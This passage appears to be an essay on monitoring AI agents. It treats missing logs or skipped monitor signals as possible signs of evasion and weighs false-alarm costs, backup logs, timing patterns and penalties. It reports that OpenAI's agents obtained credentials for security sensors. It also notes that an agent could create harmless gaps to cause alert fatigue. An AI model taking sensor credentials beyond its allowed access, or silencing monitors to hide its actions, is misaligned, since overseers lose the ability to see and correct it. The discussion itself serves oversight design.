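Missing data can be a reason to raise an alert, especially when the gap comes at a convenient time for the monitored party. For an AI agent, the gap might be an hour without logs, a monitor that nobody switched on or a regular report that doesn't appear. If a monitor sends a short signal every minute, a missed signal can reveal the gap and trigger an alert. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors in July, so a sensor that stops reporting may not simply be faulty.

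But most gaps will have innocent causes. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents a day and 1% of the runs lose some of their logs through crashes or updates. That makes 3,650 gaps a year. If only one of them hides a real incident, pausing a run for six hours at every gap would lose almost 22,000 hours of work to catch it. The pauses would also cause alert fatigue, which an agent or employee with something to hide could speed up by creating harmless gaps.

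A backup copy of the logs, held by a separate team or the cloud provider, would remove most of these false alarms. If software could fill 95% of the gaps from the copy, people would have to check about 180 a year, or one every two days. The developer could then pause a run over an unexplained gap only if the agent had internet access or dangerous tools, and review the other gaps later.

The timing of gaps can also be more informative than their number. Suppose 20% of runs are high-risk and the logs have 40 gaps. If gaps occurred at random, about eight would fall in high-risk runs, so if 20 do, chance is very unlikely to explain it. But high-risk runs may be more complicated and crash more often, just as air monitors may need servicing before a forecast spell of bad air. A suspicious pattern is therefore a good reason to demand an explanation, but weak grounds for a fine.

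The consequences should be more serious if the developer can't explain the gap. Mu and colleagues suggest filling in missing pollution data with estimates, so that switching off a monitor no longer improves the average. An agent's missing actions can't be estimated from the behaviour of its neighbours, so an evaluator could instead count an unexplained gap as a failed safety check. This would give the developer a reason to keep good backups, although it would be hardest on small companies with unreliable systems. A short grace period for new systems would help them, provided it didn't become another 25% allowance.
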